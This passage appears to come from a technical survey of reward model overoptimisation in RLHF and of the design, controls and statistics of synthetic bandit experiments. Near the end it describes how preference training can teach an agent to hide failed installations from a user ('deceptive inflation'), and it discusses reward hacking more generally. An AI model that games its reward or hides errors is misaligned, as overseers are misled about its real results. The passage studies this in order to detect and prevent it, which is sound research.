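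In the bandit, suppose five reward models score A, B and C correctly but had so little training data on E that their scores for it are 4, 2, 0, −1 and −3. Training on the first model alone at 1/β = 2 gives a true value of −2.15. The mean score for E is 0.4, the lowest is −3, and the mean minus half the variance is −2.5. Training with any of these three scores instead gives a true value of about 0.85. If all five models scored E at 4, none of the three methods would help, because each would also give E a score of 4.

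Coste and colleagues used open models, with 7 billion parameters in the gold model, 1.4 billion in the policy, and 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion in the proxies. They trained the proxies on gold labels for 46,000 prompts, either leaving the labels correct or flipping 25% of them to imitate disagreement between human labellers.

For best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% without label noise and by up to about 75% with it. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. With noisy labels, optimising the ensemble's mean eventually lowered the gold score, because one badly wrong model can still raise the average.

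The percentage gains depend on where the gold score's zero lies, so win-rates are a useful second measure. With noisy labels, the ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies won about 58% of comparisons with single proxies. With the largest proxies, the mean and uncertainty-weighted methods won 72% and 74%. An ensemble can therefore still help when the reward model is almost as large as the policy.

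With PPO, the cautious methods alone reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it with no notable loss in the gold score. With a single proxy, removing it required a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. Most of the benefit of using an ensemble came from the first four or five members.

These results support using ensembles against errors that vary with the random seed. Every member learned from the same labels and started from the same pretrained model, so they could all share a mistake that comes from either source.

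### Direct alignment

Policies trained with methods such as DPO can still get worse with further optimisation, even though these methods have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods: IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven strengths of KL penalty.

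The preference labels in this experiment came from an existing dataset, not a gold reward model, and GPT-4 judged how often each policy's summaries beat the dataset's own. The study therefore tests whether the pattern appears under a different measure, but not how well the policies scored on the reward that produced their labels.

The win-rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased for DPO, IPO and SLiC, though IPO was less prone to this decline. Under weak KL penalties, policies often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The accuracy of the reward implied by a DPO or SLiC policy had little or no relation to the policy's win-rate.

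Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the win-rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the same shape as Gao's best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the experiment doesn't show which formula is right. With 256 test prompts, a win-rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, which makes similar curves hard to distinguish. Neither formula can hold indefinitely for a win-rate, because both eventually fall below zero.

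The smallest DPO policy overoptimised most. This may be another case of larger reward models being more robust, because a DPO policy also serves as its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. The result therefore may not conflict with Gao's finding that policy size made little difference.

Rafailov and colleagues also show how a bad response can gain probability without appearing in the data. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, one label prefers the first, and another label prefers the second. A policy that gives each response half the time minimises the DPO loss. So does a policy that nearly always gives a third response and splits the remaining probability equally between the first two, because the loss depends only on the ratio of those two responses' probabilities. The loss is the same even if the third response is as bad as E.

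### Repeated rounds of RLHF

Developers can collect new comparisons once the policy has moved, then train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and neither α nor β changes between rounds, the final gold score is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With k rounds, the gain over a single round of the same total length is βd log k. Differentiating the formula shows that the peak moves k times as far out and becomes k times as high. Four rounds would quadruple the largest attainable increase in true reward, but this increase can't keep growing with k if some response has the highest possible true reward. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short.

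Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled the pairs of answers, and a new 70-million-parameter proxy learned from the labels. Most versions of the experiment used eight random seeds.

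In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank over successive rounds, but the improvements diminished after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every version.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. A pooled dataset is larger in every round, so part of the benefit could come from having more labels. But the policies also improved substantially when each reward model used only the newest 1,000 prompts, which suggests comparisons from the current policy help even when the amount of data stays the same.

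The most reliable approach was to restart each round from the original policy and keep only what the new reward model had learned. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. In one version, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, partly because the policy's responses had become less varied.

This isn't an exact test of Gao's formula, which divides a fixed distance into shorter rounds. Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 PPO steps per round with a very weak KL penalty, and often went well past the peak. They also restarted from the original policy, which breaks the assumption that the distances from each round add up. Still, the flattening after three rounds doesn't support the prediction that the peak grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

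### Which of Gao's findings have held

The basic pattern has held up best. Coste and colleagues reproduced it with open models and a different gold model, though for best-of-n they saw the decline within their range of n only with label noise. Wolf and colleagues also found it in their first round. It is common in language models trained on imperfect proxies, but the bandit shows that an imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce it.

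Later experiments have also reproduced the benefits of more data and larger reward models. Coste and colleagues found both benefits, and Wolf and colleagues got better results from proxies with 160 million parameters than from those with 70 million.

The exact formulas are less certain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proposes a different law, in which performance grows roughly as

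√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. Its experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies built from models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, for both best-of-n sampling and policies of the exp(r/β) kind.

When K is small, this law agrees with the start of Gao's best-of-n curve, because the gain is proportional to √K, which is d. As K grows, the law levels off at a height set by the amount of data, whereas Gao's curves turn down. The two are compatible if the new law describes the most a policy can gain, since a policy optimised past that point can still get worse. The law also gives a simple formula for the effect of data, which Gao's results lacked. It implies that extra labels help little, since going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises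 √(log M) by only 12%.

Gao's findings on policy size and the KL penalty have been tested less. Wolf and colleagues cited the policy-size finding to justify using a small policy, but did not vary its size. Coste and colleagues found that a small penalty works well with an ensemble and that a single proxy needs a much larger one. But they measured the gold score at the end of training, whereas Gao's claim is about the gold score at equal KL divergence. An experimenter could test that claim in the bandit or in a language model by saving policies throughout training, with and without the penalty, and comparing their hidden rewards at equal KL divergence.

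## Design mistakes and the controls that expose them

An experiment should use the hidden reward r* only to generate the labels and to do the final grading. If r* influences anything else, or if the comparison gives one method an advantage, the experiment can produce a precise but wrong answer. Most of these mistakes make the new method look better than it is, and most can be exposed by a control that takes little extra work.

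### Choosing a checkpoint by hidden reward

Training produces a series of *checkpoints*, or saved copies of the policy. An experimenter who has r* can easily grade them all and report the best one.

Suppose a run in the four-reply world saves 20 checkpoints with an average true value of 1.49, and the experimenter grades each on 100 sampled replies, so each grade has a standard error of about 0.079. The table shows the average results when the checkpoints are equally good and when their true values vary with a standard deviation of 0.05.

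| | Equally good | True values vary |
|---|---|---|
| Average true value of the 20 checkpoints | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Best checkpoint's grade on the replies used to choose it | 1.64 | 1.67 |
| Same checkpoint's true value | 1.49 | 1.54 |

The highest of 20 normal draws averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so noise alone produces an apparent gain of 0.15 in the first column. Regrading the chosen checkpoint on fresh replies exposes this error.

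In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Chang, Zhang and Wu measured the same effect in language models trained on worked examples. Across 75 training runs, they chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points on those questions, but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

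Fresh replies only partly fix the second column. The chosen checkpoint is truly 0.05 better than average, but the experimenter used r* to find it, which a developer with only preference labels could not do. Exact grading has the same problem. In the bandit where the reward model overrates response E, an experimenter who stops at the highest hidden reward gets a true value of 0.38, but a developer who sees only the proxy reward could continue until the true value fell to −2.15.

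This kind of leakage can also help a baseline. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes a version of PPO that stops before overoptimisation begins. The experimenters chose the stopping point by training policies without a KL penalty and finding where the gold model's score started to fall. A new method that beats this baseline has passed a harder test than necessary, but a developer without the gold model could not expect to match the baseline's score.

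The experimenter should instead fix a selection rule that uses only information a developer would have. One option is to collect extra labels that compare each checkpoint's responses with the reference policy's, and count them towards the label budget. In the bandit with response E, the Bradley-Terry win-rate against the reference policy peaks at 59% when 1/β is about 1. The true value there is 0.36, close to the maximum of 0.38. With 1,000 labels per setting, the standard error of each win-rate is about 1.6 percentage points. This is usually precise enough to show that 1/β = 1.5, where the win-rate is 54%, is worse, but not to locate the peak exactly.

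The best hidden reward reached during the run is still worth reporting as a reference. *Don't stop me now* (2026), which studies when to stop training classifiers, uses the best test score this way, measuring how far each selection rule falls short of it but never using it to choose a checkpoint.

### Tuning one method more than another

The same selection effect applies to *hyperparameters*, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the KL weight. Suppose a new method and a baseline are equally good, and every average has a standard error of 0.028. If the experimenter tries 20 settings of the new method and one of the baseline, the best of the 20 will appear better than the baseline by about 0.05.

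Testing the winning settings on fresh worlds removes this illusion, but a method can still have a real advantage just because it was tuned better. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a simulated landing task on which the deep-learning algorithm DQN looks much worse than a new competitor. DQN's settings came from a different task, and its performance improved greatly after retuning. The paper recommends trying the same number of hyperparameter combinations for each method, even if one has more hyperparameters. For example, if a method with one hyperparameter is tested at six values, a method with two could be tested at three values of one combined with two of the other.

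*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* attributes its method's long-run advantage in the online bandits to "an appropriate choice" of α, a parameter that the maximum-likelihood baseline lacks. If the experimenters chose α by looking at regret, they used r* to tune the new method. A stricter test would tune α on one set of worlds and measure regret on another.

It is acceptable to tune settings using r* on separate worlds if the experimenter freezes those settings before opening the test worlds. The write-up should then state that the result applies to a developer who can practise on similar problems. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, similarly recommend using separate seeds for tuning and testing, because the best settings can depend strongly on the seed.

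Evaluating with many seeds doesn't make up for choosing hyperparameters with too few. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that each used three seeds to choose hyperparameters and 250 to evaluate them. The conclusions varied so much that the paper calls this design "effectively useless" for evaluating DQN on the landing task. With 100 seeds for tuning, the experiments reliably distinguished DQN from one competitor but still couldn't separate two other algorithms.

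### Grading on the training contexts

Reusing contexts makes a reward model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a flexible model is trained on thousands of contexts, each with one pair of replies and one Bradley-Terry label, and memorises every label. The pairs have the same mix of reward gaps as those in the four-reply world.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels used for training | 100% |
| Hidden reward on the training pairs | 81.8% |
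| Fresh labels for the training pairs | 71.8% |
| Hidden reward in new contexts | 50% |

Even grading with the hidden true reward r* doesn't expose memorisation if the test pairs are the same as the training pairs, because most of the memorised labels are correct. The experimenter should split the contexts into training and test sets before sampling any pairs. Splitting only the pairs is not enough, because a model trained on A beating B and B beating C can infer that A beats C in the same context.

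Language-model experiments also need a check for duplicates between the training and evaluation data. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, chooses checkpoints on a separate set of questions and discards any questions that also appear in the training data. In a small bandit that lists every context, the policy's true value over the full list is still correct for that bandit, but it isn't evidence that the method works in unseen contexts.

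### Counting seeds as worlds

A training seed changes the random choices inside a run, such as the initial weights. A new world has a new r*, and usually new contexts, responses and reference policy. Running fifty seeds in one world shows how reliably a method learns that world's reward, but provides almost no evidence about other rewards.

If 50 independent worlds are each run once and the results have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their average is 0.2/√50 = 0.028, and a 95% interval extends about 0.057 on either side. If several runs share a world, the standard error is √(B/m + W/(mk)), the same formula used earlier for replies sampled within contexts. Here m is the number of worlds, k is the number of seeds per world, B is the variance between worlds, and W is the variance between seeds within a world. The next table uses 50 runs in each row, with B = 0.03 and W =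 0.01, so the total variance is still 0.2².

| Design | Standard error if all runs count as independent | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 world, 50 seeds | 0.014 | 0.174 |
| 10 worlds, 5 seeds each | 0.027 | 0.057 |
| 50 worlds, 1 seed each | 0.028 | 0.028 |

An experimenter who uses only one world therefore understates the uncertainty about a typical world by a factor of 12, and can't detect this from the data, because estimating B requires more than one world.

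The simplest remedy is to average the results across seeds within each world and treat each world as one observation. A *bootstrap* also accounts for the grouping of seeds by world, without assuming a normal distribution. The experimenter repeatedly draws worlds with replacement, keeps each world's seeds together, and recalculates the average. Chang and colleagues did this with 20,000 repetitions, using model and training configurations in place of worlds.

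Neither method can account for a rare failure that is absent from the sample. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes a task in which DQN failed badly in about 5% of runs. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including no such failure. For one set of ten runs, all four of the narrower confidence intervals the paper tried missed the true average. If a method fails in 5% of worlds, a sample of 50 worlds still has an 8% chance of including no failures. Experimenters should therefore plot every world's result, not just the average.

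Papers don't always make clear what varied between runs. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* averages 50 independent runs in worlds with random rewards, but doesn't say whether each run had a new reward. *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* says it sampled a new environment for every run, although its table gives averages over 100 environments without standard errors. A gold reward model is also a single world, however many prompts it scores. Gao and colleagues listed tests in other environments and experimental setups as future work.

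### Choosing worlds after seeing the results

Suppose a new method and an old one are equally good, and an experimenter compares them in ten kinds of world. The new method has a 22% chance of winning at least one comparison by a margin that would occur by luck only 2.5% of the time in any single comparison. If the experimenter reports only that comparison, readers can't tell that it was the best of ten.

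The control for lucky or selectively reported wins is to write down the distribution of worlds in advance, report every kind of world tested, and repeat any surprising win on new draws. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (2026) follows part of this practice in a bandit with an early signal that is easy to measure and a true outcome that is harder to measure. The bandit has 512 contexts, eight actions and 256 candidate policies. The experimenters specified in advance how often the 255 competitors would differ from the best policy in the contexts where disagreement was possible. They used the same policies in every variant, so differences between variants can't come from a lucky draw of policies.

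Designing a world to favour a method is legitimate if the experimenter explains why. *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* deliberately gives contexts a much larger effect than actions, because its method is meant to handle that imbalance and most existing benchmarks don't contain it. The results support using the method only where contexts dominate. The paper also checks whether the method that collected the training data affected the comparison, and finds no noticeable difference.

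### Unequal KL divergence and unequal label budgets

In the four-reply world, doubling the rewards raised the policy's true value at the same β from 1.49 to 1.84 only because the policy moved further from the reference policy. An experimenter who compares methods only at the same β may therefore be comparing the scales of their reward models.

Running each method at several KL weights shows whether two methods differ only in reward scale, because if they do, they will trace the same curve of true value against KL divergence. Equal KL divergence is not a fair basis for comparing methods as different as best-of-n sampling and PPO, so the experimenter should show both curves and the policy that each method's own selection rule picks.

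Unequal label budgets cause a similar bias. When errors shrink with the square root of the number of labels, a method with twice as many labels has errors about 29% smaller even if its algorithm is no better. The budget should include labels used for validation, choosing checkpoints and any starting dataset. Testing at only one budget can still favour one method, so *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) measures the gap from the best KL-penalised policy at a range of budgets. It also compares its practical method for choosing pairs with an oracle method.

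### Four control runs

| Control | Expected result | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Train the policy on r* itself | It reaches the best policy under the KL penalty | The optimiser or the grading code is faulty |
| Replace every label with a coin flip | Accuracy on the hidden reward averages 50% | Information about r* is entering by another route |
| Keep adding labels in a realisable world | The reward model converges to r* | The labels, the choice of pairs or the fitting method is faulty, or the world isn't realisable |
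| Give all methods the same worlds and labels | Differences between methods become less noisy | The methods respond to worlds differently, or the pairing is broken |

A policy trained directly on r\* in the four-reply world at β = 1 should reach a true value of 1.493. If it reaches only 1.0, no improvement to the reward model can be expected to close the gap, and comparisons between reward models will partly measure how well they suit a weak optimiser.

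In the shuffled-label control, a coin flip decides the winner of each comparison, and the rest of the pipeline stays the same, including the selection rule. This makes selection by hidden reward easy to detect. With four replies, a reward model trained on coin flips ranks A first a quarter of the time. If the experimenter trains 20 such models and keeps the policy with the highest hidden reward, there is a 99.7% chance that this policy gives A. The experimenter would then report an almost perfect policy even though the labels contain no information.

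The result of this control should be compared with the average over many shuffles, which may differ from the reference policy's true value. In the bandit with response E, the reference policy has a true value of about zero because E is rare. If the scores are pure noise, a policy that always gives the top-scored response would give E a quarter of the time, and its true value would average −1.25.

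In the four-reply world, adding Bradley-Terry labels should shrink the error in the fitted gap between A and B. If the labels are spread evenly over the six pairs, the standard error should be about 0.18 after 600 labels, 0.09 after 2,400 and 0.018 after 60,000. If the error stops shrinking as labels are added, the experimenter should first check that the learner assumes the same rationality constant as the labeller, and then that the pairs connect all the replies. With deterministic labels, only the ranking should converge.

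**Pairing.** Suppose two methods' results each have a standard deviation of 0.2 across worlds and a correlation of 0.9, because hard worlds are hard for both. With 50 worlds per method, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.013 if both methods run on the same worlds and 0.040 if they run on separate ones. Reaching the same precision with separate worlds would take ten times as many per method.

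Giving two methods the same random seed doesn't guarantee that they face the same world and labeller. As *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* explains, neural networks of different sizes draw different quantities of random numbers when they are initialized, so everything drawn afterwards differs too. The world, the labeller and the learner each need a separate random number generator. Methods that choose their own pairs can't share a dataset, but the experimenter can fix the labeller's answer to every possible pair in advance. The experimenter can also enter the same method twice under two names, with different training seeds. If one copy reliably beats the other, the code is treating them differently.

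### A diagnostic tested where the truth is known

Controls like these can also validate a diagnostic before anyone uses it on a real system. In August 2026, a team at the online marketplace Thumbtack did this for bandits that choose which push notification to send (Lee, Dash and colleagues, *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*). The outcome the team cares about, such as a purchase, arrives weeks later, so the bandit learns from a fast proxy reward. The diagnostic uses only logged data to check whether the proxy favours the right messages and whether the bandit can learn from it.

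One generator has five kinds of user and five messages. A user converts with probability 0.40 after the matching message and 0.15 after any other. A policy that ignores the user has a conversion rate of 0.20, and the best policy has a rate of 0.40, an improvement of 100%. The diagnostic correctly showed that no single message was better overall and that personalising messages was worthwhile, and it estimated the improvement at 104%.

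In a negative control, messages differed slightly in quality, but which user received them made no difference, so personalisation had no benefit. Over 100 seeds, the estimated gain from personalisation ranged from −0.1% with three messages to −5.9% with 20. When personalisation did matter, the estimates were 72% and 143%, close to the true values of 71% and 146% calculated from the generator's probabilities. The control also showed that comparing a personalised policy with random choice can be misleading. With five messages, the policy beat random choice by 11.6% even though personalisation had no benefit, because it had learned to send a better message to everyone.

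Another test gave the worst messages the largest bonus in the proxy. The proxy still had a correlation of +0.77 with conversions across individual users, because users who converted scored higher within each message. But the correlation across message averages was −1, and a policy that maximised the proxy earned 50% less than random choice. In a matched control with the bonuses reversed, the policy found the best message. The correlation across users was almost the same, at +0.80, so only the correlation across messages, which was now +1, distinguished the two cases.

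Lee, Dash and colleagues acknowledge that they built the generator to contain each effect, so their synthetic tests can show that the diagnostic detects a problem, but not how often the problem occurs. They therefore repeated the tests on public data, including a forest-cover dataset with seven classes. There, they gave rare classes more weight to make a classifier's confidence an increasingly bad proxy. At a weighting strength of 2, the policy was 27% less accurate than always choosing the best single class, but the correlation across classes was still +0.21, and it became negative only at a strength of 3. The check would have missed this moderate failure, and tests at correlations of −1 and +1 could not have revealed that weakness. A diagnostic needs controls of intermediate difficulty as well as clear successes and failures.

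### A complete protocol

The pseudocode below is for a bandit experiment with a reward model and a policy. Only `label` and `grade` can read the hidden true reward r*, except in the control that trains on r*.

```
BEFORE THE TEST WORLDS
  fix the world generator, methods, label budgets, KL weights,
      selection rule, main measure, M worlds and K seeds
  for each method:
      try the same number of settings on separate tuning worlds
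      freeze one setting

RUN
  for world w = 1 to M:
      draw r*, contexts, responses and reference policy
      split contexts into TRAIN, SELECT and TEST
      for each label budget n:
          reserve n_select of the n labels for selection
          D = label(pairs from TRAIN, n - n_select)
          for seed k = 1 to K:
              for each method:
                  R = fit_reward_model(D, seed k)
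                  P = train policies on R at every KL weight
                  V = label(P against reference policy on SELECT,
                            n_select)
                  choose one policy from P using V
                  save R, P and the chosen policy

CONTROLS
  repeat with r* in place of R
  repeat with coin-flip labels in both D and V
  in realisable worlds, repeat with 4, 16 and 64 times the labels
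  enter one method twice under different names

GRADE, after freezing every choice
  for each saved reward model and policy:
      grade(accuracy, true value, regret and KL on TEST)
  average over seeds within each world
  subtract one method's result from the other's in each world
  bootstrap the differences by resampling whole worlds
```

An experiment that compares several methods with a baseline needs wider intervals. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, so five comparisons with an overall error rate of 5% would each use a 99% interval.

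### What to report

- The formula or generator for r*, its scale, and whether the reward model and policy can represent the best answer.
- The labelling rule and the total number of labels, including those used for selection.
- The number of worlds and the number of seeds in each.
- How many settings the experimenter tried for each method, and on which worlds.
- The rule for choosing checkpoints, and every place where r* was available.
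- Accuracy on the hidden reward, true value, regret against a named policy, and KL divergence.
- Paired differences with intervals across worlds, and a plot of every world.
- The results of all the control runs, including those that failed.

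## What the results say about pipelines with real people

Researchers draw three kinds of conclusion from synthetic experiments, and each needs different evidence. A *counterexample* shows that a method can fail even under favourable conditions. A *mechanism* links a particular cause to an effect. A *forecast* is an estimate of how large an effect will be in a pipeline with human labellers.

### Counterexamples, mechanisms and forecasts

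A failure in a single synthetic world can disprove a universal claim. For example, the failure with the overrated reply D disproves the claim that a reward model with 99.7% accuracy always leads to a good policy. The world must meet the claim's conditions, so a failure with deterministic labels can't disprove a theorem about Bradley-Terry labels. A counterexample also doesn't show how often the same failure happens with people.

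To support a mechanism, the experimenter has to change only the suspected cause. In the bandit with response E, correcting E's score alone raised the true value from −2.15 to 0.85 at the same strength of optimisation, so the error in E's score caused the damage. Repeating the test in other synthetic worlds shows whether the mechanism depends on something peculiar to the first. Applying the result to a pipeline with real people also requires evidence that the pipeline contains the same cause.

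Synthetic worlds can't forecast the size of an effect with real people, however many are run, because that size depends on quantities the experimenter chose. Shrinking every reward to a tenth of its size didn't change the ranking of A and B, but it increased the number of labels needed to establish that ranking from about ten to about 1,100. Adding more worlds makes the average over the experimenter's generator more precise, but human preferences don't come from that generator.

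The general shape of the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted may carry over to people, but the coefficients are specific to particular models and data. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), for instance, the gold reward under best-of-n sampling did not rise and then fall as n increased to 256, but a developer couldn't conclude from this that n = 256 is safe with people.

### Labels and intent

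Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways a policy can overoptimise. It can exploit differences between the reward model and the labels, which they measured, or differences between the labels and what people really want. Their design can't measure the second kind because it treats the gold model's labels as the truth. Their example of the second kind is a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. The labels rewarded the appearance, so a reward model that fitted them perfectly would have rewarded it too.

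They also doubted that their models were capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model. If later systems can do this, the fitted curves may no longer hold.

An experimenter can simulate the first of these gaps by using one reward to produce the labels and another to grade the policy, but it is hard to decide how the two should differ.

### Labellers who see only part of the work

One way to choose the difference is to limit what the labeller sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. If the log shows no error, the user can't tell whether the agent left the system alone or concealed a failed installation.

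Suppose the outcomes have the rewards below, and the labeller believes that 80% of silent logs come from an agent that did nothing.

| Outcome | True reward | What the labeller sees | Labeller's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeds | 3 | Success message | 3 |
| Agent does nothing | 0 | Silent log | −0.4 |
| Installation fails, error shown | −1 | Error message | −1 |
| Installation fails, error hidden | −2 | Silent log | −0.4 |

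The estimated reward for a silent log is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4. A simulated Bradley-Terry labeler using these estimates prefers a hidden failure to a visible one 65% of the time, compared with 27% if it used the true rewards. Collecting more labels doesn't correct this mistake, as with B-Pref's short-sighted teacher.

If half of all installations succeed, an agent that shows its errors has a true value of 1 and an average learned reward of 1. An agent that hides them has a true value of 0.5 but an average learned reward of 1.3, so training teaches the agent to hide errors. This happens whenever the labeller thinks that more than half of silent logs are harmless.

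Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for a policy looking better than it is. In *overjustification*, a policy gives up true reward to make a good impression, for example by cluttering the log with unnecessary detail. Lang and colleagues prove that if events fully determine what the labeller sees, a policy that maximises the labeller's estimates is either truly optimal or shows at least one of these failures. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a labeller who otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry rule.

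Knowing what the labeller believes only sometimes helps the learner. In the example, the labels show only that 80% of the value of doing nothing plus 20% of the value of a hidden failure equals −0.4. The true values of 0 and −2 fit, but so do −0.5 and 0, which would make hiding errors the best policy. A second group of labellers with a different known belief about silent logs would resolve this ambiguity. Lang and colleagues show that the ambiguity disappears in some settings but in others is large enough to allow arbitrarily high regret.

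### Actions with later consequences

A bandit can represent the installation example if each response is a complete installation, but it can't represent how one action limits the next. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step and can't get up. Over 100 steps it has a 63% chance of falling, while a bandit that treated every step as a separate problem would record a failure rate of 1%.

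A scripted teacher may not take a robot's fall into account, but a person watching can. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared scripted and human teachers on simulated robot tasks. In one pair of clips, the scripted teacher ranked a four-legged robot higher because it was closer to its goal, while the human teacher preferred the other robot because the first had flipped over.

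The researchers trained three kinds of reward model on each teacher's labels. The standard model scores each step on its own, the second also takes earlier steps into account, and the researchers' own Preference Transformer also learns which steps matter most. The table gives the average performance of policies trained on each model. For the maze, hopping and walking, 100 is an expert's score, and for the robot arm, the figures are success rates.

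| Tasks | Labels | Standard | With memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Maze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Hopping and walking | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The two older models did worse with human labels than with scripted ones in all three groups of tasks. In the maze, Preference Transformer led the model with memory by 11 points with scripted labels and by 25 with human labels. For hopping and walking, the top model changed with the type of label. That reversal comes from one of the four datasets, on which results varied widely between runs. Without that dataset, Preference Transformer leads with both types of label.

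Kim and colleagues found high rates of disagreement between the teachers on every task and concluded that tests with scripted teachers can mislead. But the policies' scores come from the benchmark's reward, which also produced the scripted labels, so a lower score with human labels may mean that the human wanted something the benchmark doesn't measure. In a separate comparison of maze policies, human evaluators also preferred Preference Transformer. However, the researchers were both the labellers and the evaluators, although they hid which method had produced each clip.

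### Gold reward models that share the proxy's mistakes

A gold reward model's errors count as correct, so the proxy learns them from the gold model's labels. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, every reward model also had the GPT-3 architecture, which may have made the gold model easier for the proxies to imitate than people would be. Gao and colleagues mention the correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer.

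The normal-noise model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the reward people want has a variance of 1, the gold model adds errors with a variance of 0.5, and the proxy shares those errors and adds its own with the same variance. On average, the gold reward then rises by (1 + 0.5)/2 = 75% of any gain in proxy reward, but the reward people want rises by only 1/2 = 50% of it. Shared errors can also hide a failure completely. If both models overrate a response like E, the gold score keeps rising as the policy moves towards it.

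Some recent experiments choose gold models that differ more from the proxies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a Llama-based gold model with small Pythia and Qwen proxies. It switches to GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger proxies because the gold model has to be more capable than the proxy.

Another approach is to use several graders. The two gold models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* correlate at 0.925 on reference outputs. The one built on Qwen favours Qwen's responses by about 0.05 standard deviations relative to the one built on Llama. The study checked one set of its results under each gold model, their average and a separate judge, and the effects had the same direction each time. This makes it unlikely that those results depend on one model's quirks. But agreement on reference outputs is weak evidence about the unusual responses that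 optimisation produces, and all the graders could make the same mistake.

A gold model trained on human preferences brings the experiment closer to real labels. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tests a way of hedging against errors in the proxy. The first test used a proxy whose highest scores had been deliberately distorted, and the second used proxies trained on labels from AlpacaRM, a gold model trained on human preference data. In both tests, hedging gave a better trade-off between reward and distortion of the policy. The second test is more realistic, but its true reward still comes from a model rather than directly from people.

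### Simulated annotators that stand in for people

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether simulated labels lead to the same conclusions as human ones. They trained models with several methods, using labels from prompted language models, and had simulated judges compare the results with Davinci003, an OpenAI model. They then repeated this with human labels and human judges. The table gives the win-rates for the methods they tested both ways. The two supervised methods learn from example answers and use no preference labels.

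| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 sampling | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (training on best-of-n outputs) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised training, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Supervised training, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Further training on preferred replies | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the supervised methods, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.94. The paper's headline figure of 0.98 also includes systems the researchers didn't train, such as GPT-4 and the raw LLaMA model. These systems differ so much in quality that almost any judge would rank them correctly.

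The sizes of the effects transferred less reliably. Compared with supervised training on 10,000 examples, PPO raised the win-rate by 10 or 11 points in both settings, but expert iteration raised it by 5.2 points in simulation and only 1.4 with people. Further training on preferred replies barely changed the win-rate in simulation and lowered it by 6.4 points with people. Each win-rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could explain part of the differences between simulation and people.

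A simulated labeller can agree with people on most individual pairs and still mislead experimenters about the effects of training. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 66% of the time. As optimisation got stronger, win-rates rose and then fell with human labels and judges, but never fell with the GPT-4 labels and judge. An experimenter using only GPT-4 would therefore have concluded that much stronger optimisation was safe. The GPT-4 labels also made best-of-1,024 sampling look much better than PPO, contrary to the human results.

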